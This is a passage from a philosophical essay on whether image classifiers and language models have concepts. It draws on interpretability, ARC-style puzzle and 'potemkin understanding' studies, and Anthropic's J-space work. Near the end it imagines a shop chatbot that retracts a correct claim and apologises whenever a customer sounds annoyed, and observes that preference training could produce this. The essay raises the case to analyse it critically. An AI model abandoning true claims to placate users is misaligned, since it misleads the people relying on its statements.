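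Naming features by looking at pictures is risky, because people are good at finding something the pictures have in common. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with ones that are partly or wholly random. In one comparison, on a language model, the directions stayed fixed while the rest of the autoencoder learned. This version scored 0.669 on a test of how well a single feature indicates some property of a text, against 0.721 for a fully trained one. The gap was wider when researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour (0.562 against 0.720). With the vision network CLIP, some trained features at two of the four layers examined were clearer than random ones, but many at the other two were ambiguous. So training adds something, but similar-looking pictures are weak evidence that the network itself has a feature for what they share.

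If a direction does respond to stripes, this shows only that part of the network discriminates striped things, which is the sorting sense of "concept". The coextension problem also returns, because the direction might respond to any high-contrast parallel lines, including the shadow of a blind. A probe may show even less, because it shows that someone *could* use the layer's activity to sort striped things, but the network may not use that information.

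Changing the activity is a better test. If shifting the network's activity for a picture of a horse in the "striped" direction makes it answer "zebra", the direction affects what the network does. But it might still be only one step in sorting zebras, like the metal block between the record-changer's feeler and its arm. The evidence would be stronger if the same direction helped one system describe a striped cup, find the striped shirt in a drawer and judge whether two flags have the same pattern. We could also test it on combinations absent from training, as Evans's condition suggests. To meet Camp's condition, the system would have to use the direction when no stripes were in view, for example to work out how a plain wall would look with striped wallpaper.

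Some evidence suggests that features can serve more than one task. Geirhos and colleagues built a system that locates objects on top of a ResNet-50 trained on both ordinary and repainted pictures. It scored 75.1 on a standard test, compared with 70.7 for a system based on an ordinary ResNet-50. However, engineers had to connect the features to the new task and train the system to use them, whereas a child doesn't need anybody to connect what she sees with what she can say about it.

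### Buckner's defence of abstraction

Philosophers sympathetic to empiricism have a better argument than the discovery of a feature for stripes. Buckner argues that convolutional networks show how Locke could have been right about general ideas. Locke thought the general idea of a triangle must be neither equilateral nor scalene, but "all and none of these at once", which George Berkeley ridiculed because nobody can picture such a triangle.

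Each picture can be treated as a point in a space where similar pictures are close together. At first, a chair seen from the front may be closer to a table seen from the front than to the same chair seen from above. Buckner borrows a comparison in which each category is a sheet of paper, and the sheets are crumpled together into a ball. Each layer of the network unfolds the sheets a little by reducing the effect of differences in position, size and angle, until a simple boundary can separate chairs from tables. The general idea of a triangle could then be a region of the unfolded space that contains triangles of every kind but is not a picture of any of them.

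Buckner calls this process transformational abstraction. He adds that related networks can reverse it and produce new pictures of chairs from points in the region. David Hume thought we could not explain how the mind finds suitable examples when it reasons about a general class. These networks suggest at least part of an explanation, because they can go from a category back to particular chairs.

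The anagrams support this account, though more strongly for newer networks than for the older kind Buckner had in mind. In the final layers of the large transformer EVA-CLIP, two wolves made of different pieces produced more similar activity than a wolf and an elephant made of the same pieces. Throughout ResNet-50, having the same pieces mattered more than showing the same animal. So EVA-CLIP, unlike the record-changer, had come to represent the two wolves as alike despite their different details.

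But Buckner claims only that these networks have "subjective category representations". He explicitly does not claim that they have concepts in Frege's sense, which would require agreement between people and objective standards of correctness. His claim is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the networks have anything that could be mistaken.

A follower of Dretske could reply that a network, like the pigeons, can be wrong by a standard that comes from its own training. But suppose the people who labelled its training pictures of breast tissue had always mistaken one kind of benign tissue for cancer. A network that repeated their mistake would be doing exactly what its training had rewarded. We could still call it wrong because its designers wanted it to detect cancer, but that standard would come from the designers, as it did with the record-changer.

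Another doubt is whether a classifier represents *objects* at all. Some of the texture pictures that Geirhos and colleagues used showed many copies of one thing, such as rows of bottles, and all four networks labelled them as correctly as they labelled a single bottle. The networks seem to use "bottle" rather as Junior uses "red", for a kind of stuff. Quine held that thinking about objects requires being able to distinguish the same one from another one. Some newer systems partly address this by drawing a box around each chair in a photograph. But the boxes don't show whether two photographs are of one chair or two, whereas a person can wonder whether the chair in a shop window is the one she sold last year.

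Buckner makes a larger claim in his later book, *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*. According to *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, he argues that suitably designed and trained networks can explain a wide range of human and animal mental faculties, and he favours an architecture of several general-purpose modules. Such an architecture is a more promising place to look for concepts than a larger classifier. If a robot could remember a particular chair and use an image-generating network to work out how it would look in the next room, it could represent the chair there before moving it.

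## Language models

A language model that works only with text is nearly the reverse of a record-changer. Given "This is a 12-inch record", it can add that the record is a disc, that it won't fit a 10-inch sleeve and that it probably plays for about twenty minutes a side. But it has no feeler, so it can't respond to a 12-inch record placed next to the computer unless a person describes the record in words.

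A text-only language model discriminates strings of text, but it doesn't respond to the things the text is about. It makes inferences about red without responding to anything red, whereas Brandom's parrot responds to red things but makes no inferences. If having a concept of red requires both abilities, neither the parrot nor the model has it.

### How a model gets from "scarlet" to "red"

The program first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then passes these lists through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets the list for one token take in information from earlier ones. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, give the standard formula:

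Attn(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each token has a query (a row of Q), a key (a row of K) and a value (a row of V). The model multiplies a query by each key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. It divides each total by the square root of d, the number of entries in a key. Softmax then turns the results into shares that add up to 1, as it does with an image classifier's scores. In the text "The tomato is scarlet, so its colour is a kind of", the last token might give "scarlet" a share of 0.7, and would then take in mostly the value for "scarlet". After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and "red" should get a high one.

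Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "red", the penalty is 1.61 for a probability of 0.2 and 0.22 for a probability of 0.8. Training doesn't require anyone to give the model a rule that scarlet things are red.

Chat models usually get further training from people's preferences. Raters compare two answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r by reducing

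−ln σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer))

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the penalty is 0.31. If the scores are the other way round, it is 1.31. Engineers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. This is rather like the training that Sellars thought parents give their children, but also like the training that Levenson and colleagues gave their pigeons, so it can't show by itself that the result is a concept.

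### Inference without perception

Arai and Tsugawa think Brandom's inferentialism is a good theory of meaning for language models. Sellars denied that material inferences, such as from "This is an apple" to "This is a fruit", depend on an unstated premise. Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models also make such inferences without one. Older AI programs had logical operators built in but handled everyday inferences badly. A language model learns both everyday inferences and a rather imperfect logic from human writing.

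Arai and Tsugawa stay neutral about whether anything mental goes on in the models, so they don't quite say that the models have concepts. But someone who thinks that having a concept is just mastering a word's inferential role could say that they do. Piantadosi and Hill came close in 2022. According to *How AI Learns Words but Not Meaning*, they argued that language models probably capture the core aspects of meaning that depend on a word's role among other concepts.

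Brandom's own inferentialism does not extend easily to text-only language models. He distinguishes hyper-inferentialism, which leaves out perception, from strong inferentialism, which he accepts and which also counts the circumstances in which someone properly makes a claim, such as seeing a tomato. Arai and Tsugawa concede that text-only models may fit only the hyper version.

Arai and Tsugawa respond less convincingly to Fodor and Lepore's objection that the inference from "brown cow" to "dangerous" doesn't come from the phrase's parts. They argue that the objection requires a clean distinction between truths about meaning and truths about cows, which Quine showed to be doubtful, and that language models learn both kinds of truth in the same way. But Fodor and Lepore agreed with Quine, and took the lack of a clean distinction as a reason not to identify meaning with inferential role. Language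 models probably do learn "bachelors are unmarried" just as they learn "brown cows are dangerous", but this doesn't answer the objection.

What people tend to write next can also differ from what follows from what they have written. If everyone who wrote about bats called them blind, a model would learn to go from "bat" to "blind", even though bats can see. Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, in which people's feedback helps set the standard, but a whole community can be wrong about bats. An inferentialist could answer that people's writing also contains experiments, arguments and corrections, so a model might use one part of what it has learned to correct another. We can test whether models do this.

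### Does it need to see a tomato?

Many people think that a system cannot have concepts if it connects words only with other words, a view known as the grounding objection. *How AI Learns Words but Not Meaning* distinguishes inferential competence from referential competence, which includes calling a furry animal "cat" and fetching a hammer when asked. A text-only model has no referential competence.

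The wiring of the lamps on the modified record-changer suited colours as well as sizes, so it couldn't settle which of the two the lamps stood for. A language model connects so many words in so many ways that nobody is likely to find a second subject that fits all the connections. But fitting only one subject isn't enough to make the words stand for it, just as an imaginary coastline that happens to match only one real island isn't a map of that island.

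The best reply is that nobody imagined the connections in a language model's training text, since much of it was written by people who had seen tomatoes. A clerk who copies a surveyor's map of an island produces a map of that island even if he has never been there, and a language model may likewise be connected with tomatoes through other people. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, similarly recommends judging the models by our best theories of how words get their content, instead of by theories of how mental states get theirs.

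Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless*, reject this reply. They argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, that language models cannot plausibly have these intentions, and that neither deferring to other people nor having the right conceptual roles can replace them. This is hard to reconcile with Sellars's account of the child, who says "This is red" on seeing a tomato without performing an action. But even if they are wrong, meaningful output doesn't show that a model has concepts. A ticket machine can print a meaningful phrase like "Single to Leeds" without having a concept of Leeds.

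Someone blind from birth is a harder case for the objection. She may know everything Ben knew about red, including when to ask somebody else, and it would be odd to say that she has no concept of red because she can't pick out red things. However, she has held tomatoes and ties and talked to people in the room with her, whereas a text-only model has had no contact with anything it writes about. Her example suggests that a thinker doesn't need direct contact with the instances of every concept, but it leaves open whether a thinker needs such contact for some concepts.

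Leighton (2025), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that disputes like this one conflate different things. He uses the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between e-representation, which is roughly keeping track of one's environment, and i-representation, which is roughly having a role in a system of inferences. In these terms, a thermostat has some e-representation, and a text-only model has a great deal of i-representation. The distinction is helpful, but thinking of the ball in front of you as red requires the two to be connected.

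Sorting and inference can occur together in models that also take images. The program divides a picture into patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds these lists into the model along with those for the words. Such a model can respond to a photograph of a tomato with "red" and then add that the tomato is coloured. If engineers also connect it to tools, its output can run a program or move a robot's arm. A model with a camera and an arm could have all three kinds of pattern that Sellars required of a speaker, and Arai and Tsugawa think that models with images could fit strong inferentialism. But such a model might still lack the connections between the patterns, like the child who could pick out a red ball but couldn't conclude from seeing it that it was coloured.

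### Right answers by unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three models the same 480 puzzles as text and as images. The puzzles come from ConceptARC, a collection built around 16 simple ideas, such as inside and outside. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the change and apply it to a new grid. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stood for colours. The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid. This table gives the percentage of grids that were exactly right.

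| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with programming tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

So a model could often use an idea such as "inside" on a grid of digits and then fail with a picture of the same grid. But the share of correct grids understates how often the models found the rule. With images and tools, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29.2 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so some of their failures came from misperceiving the picture, much as Ben's trouble with red and green came from his eyes.

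When the puzzles were given as text, the accuracy of the models' grids overstated how often they had found the intended rule. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. This worked for all the examples but not for the new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the least frequent digits and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer. In the text version with tools, about 27 per cent of o3's and Gemini's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 19 per cent of Claude's and 7 per cent of people's. The human figure is uncertain, because the researchers couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules people gave for correct grids.

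This is the coextension problem again, and the stated rules help with it in a way that pecks and labels could not. In over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues examined, the model's grid matched its stated rule. The unintended rules suggest that the models often used different concepts from people. They don't show that the models lacked concepts, since sorting shapes by size and breaking ties by number would seem to take concepts if anything in these puzzles does. The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because the models got digits, which have an order, while people got colours, which don't, and nobody has yet tested people with the digits.

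### Defining a haiku and writing one

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues asked whether a model that can define a concept can also use it. We seldom check this with people, because someone who says that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables can presumably recognise one, and anyone who thinks the pattern is 5-8-5 will make predictable mistakes.

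Mancoridis and colleagues put this formally. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that assigns 1 to whatever it counts as valid and 0 to everything else. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F is the set of interpretations that human beings might have. A smallest possible set of questions S is a "keystone" if

whenever f is in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, f = f\*

A person who answers every question in S correctly must therefore have understood the concept. A language model could answer them all correctly and still go wrong elsewhere, because its interpretation may lie outside F. The researchers call this potemkin understanding.

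"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40 per cent of those that asked them to edit one. The published failure rate for classifying examples is 0.55, but on a scale where guessing, which gets half the answers wrong, scores 1, so the models got about 27 per cent wrong. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly judged that they didn't rhyme.

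A text-only model has access to haikus, which are made of words, in a way that it doesn't have access to tomatoes. Rhyme depends on sound, but most of these failures can't be due to a lack of contact with the world. They count against granting a model a concept because it can recite a definition, and against the idea that the model has a single ability it uses in several tasks, which is what a concept was supposed to be. They don't threaten Fodor's view, because he denied that having a concept consists in being good at any of these tasks.

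A more practical objection is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the same tasks to people. Many people can define the sunk cost fallacy and still miss it in a friend's account of a quarrel. To know that an error lies outside F, we would need to know what errors people make when they can give the definition. The researchers give examples that look like mistakes no such person would make, some of them convincing, but these examples don't establish a rate.

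They also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate query, to judge which it was. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement and 1 is the score for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored 0.04. But it had failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, so its consistency did not guarantee correct answers.

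### The models of 2026

In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) combined the two ideas and tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These three produced the right grid on 84 to 89 per cent of 400 public grid puzzles. For each puzzle, a model also had to do five things: write a program that carries out the rule, judge whether five pairs of grids follow it, invent a new example, repair a spoiled one, and work backwards from a finished grid. Depending on the model, it succeeded at all five on only 21 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles, the figure was 1 to 8 per cent.

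Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a solver that passed each of five unrelated tests 85 per cent of the time would pass all five only 44 per cent of the time. Ordinary unreliability also contributes. The researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles it had passed in full. Five different tests exposed a failure in 25.5 per cent of trials, and one kind of test repeated five times exposed a failure in 20.2 per cent, so most of the failures would have turned up without any change of task.

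The researchers also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was correct but its answer on another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1 per cent of the time. A low rate is to be expected, since a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer. Still, a model could write the right program and then accept a pair of grids that the program would reject. But it did each test in a separate conversation, so it couldn't consult the program. If the researchers had shown it both answers and asked which to give up, they would have come closer to testing what Allen wanted from an animal, the ability to detect its own errors.

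In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten grids to complete. The best of the openly available models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten on only 23 per cent. It got 83 per cent of the grids right in puzzles about centres, and 36 per cent in puzzles about same and different, the kind of relation that Nelson treats as a mark of concepts.

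They also trained VARC, a network with about 18 million adjustable numbers and no language, on these puzzles alone. With three examples of each rule, it got all ten grids right on 2 per cent of the puzzles. With 24 examples, it did so on 58 per cent, far more than Qwen, which had seen only three. Few people would conclude that VARC has a better grasp of "inside" than Qwen. It had simply seen more examples, as had the more successful of Katz and Wright's pigeons. So if the larger models lack concepts, their unreliability in applying rules can't be the only reason.

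Mondorf and colleagues also compared Qwen's internal activity across puzzles. Puzzles requiring the same operation, such as recolouring or removing something, produced more similar activity than puzzles requiring different operations in 73.4 per cent of comparisons, where chance is 50 per cent. For puzzles that shared an idea, such as inside and outside, the figure was 64.5 per cent. The model seems to group puzzles more by the operation required than by the ideas their designers had in mind. But as Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge, they haven't shown that the model uses these groupings to solve puzzles, a limitation that studies using probes usually share.

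### States a model can put into words

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested whether the company's model Claude uses certain of its internal states. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the researchers' new tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each internal activation affects the model's eventual words, averaged over many contexts. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If raising an activation by 0.01 raised the later score for "France" by 0.03, the entry would be 3. The lens identifies representations that the model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. The researchers call these representations the J-space.

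According to Anthropic, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to retrieve the country's capital, currency or continent. Anthropic also reports that Claude could describe what was in the J-space, bring things to mind there when asked, and use them in unwritten reasoning steps. When researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still wrote fluently and interacted normally, but it lost what they call its higher-order cognitive functions.

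This is good evidence that, within one system, some states merely discriminate while others are available for reasoning. A state that only helped to choose between "is" and "are" would resemble the record-changer's metal block, which does one job. The state for France can be used in many, which is part of what Evans's condition requires. Camp's condition is harder to judge, because although Claude can hold something in mind that it isn't writing about, it does so because someone has asked it to, and the request might be only another stimulus, like the button that lit the "12-inch" lamp.

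The lens selects states by their effect on words, so it is not very surprising that the model can report them. It is more surprising that these states also carry out unspoken steps of reasoning. The lens might miss a state that is useful in reasoning but has no ready word, so the J-space may not contain everything that deserves to be called a concept. Outside researchers have begun to examine the work. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several rounds of questions to one of the researchers, which partly shaped the final report. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

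None of this affects the grounding objection, because the state for France might be connected with France only through what people have written. It also doesn't show whether Claude would be making a mistake, by any standard of its own, if it went from "France" to "peso".

### Holding a model to what it writes

*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that language models only simulate making claims, without the commitments that Brandom requires of a speaker. It holds that their behaviour, however sophisticated, doesn't by itself make them participants in the space of reasons, and it suggests calling their outputs "degenerate speech acts".

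Suppose a record shop uses a language model to answer customers. The model writes that a disc is an original pressing, and a customer pays £500 for what turns out to be a reissue. If she complains, the model may write a retraction and an apology, but by the next day it may have no record of the conversation. It also can't refund her, so the shop will have to.

A defender of the model could reply that it does much more than the parrot during the conversation. It can give reasons for thinking that the disc is an original, recognise that a date on the label counts against this, and withdraw the claim. A man with severe amnesia certainly has concepts, and he can make a claim and defend it for as long as he remembers making it, even if he can't keep a promise he made yesterday. Small children have concepts too, although they don't have to pay for what they break. Lasting responsibility may be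 necessary for some promises, but it seems too much to require for thinking that a disc is old. Belshaw's *LLMs are "in the game, even if they're not strictly playing it"* takes its title from a similar compromise by the philosopher Pete Wolfendale. The compromise fits the record shop quite well, because other people there can use and criticise the model's claims although the model has nothing to lose by making them.

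A model can take back a claim without responding to a reason. If it apologises whenever a customer sounds annoyed, even when the disc really is an original, it has learned only to discriminate annoyed customers from others. Training on people's preferences could easily produce this. We could test for it by raising good and bad objections to both correct and mistaken claims, and seeing whether the model gives up the claims it should, for the right reasons. None of the experiments with haikus or grids did this. Even a model that passed would meet only part of Brandom's requirement, because whether the customer should treat "This is an original pressing" as the model's claim or the shop's depends partly on how she and the shop treat it.
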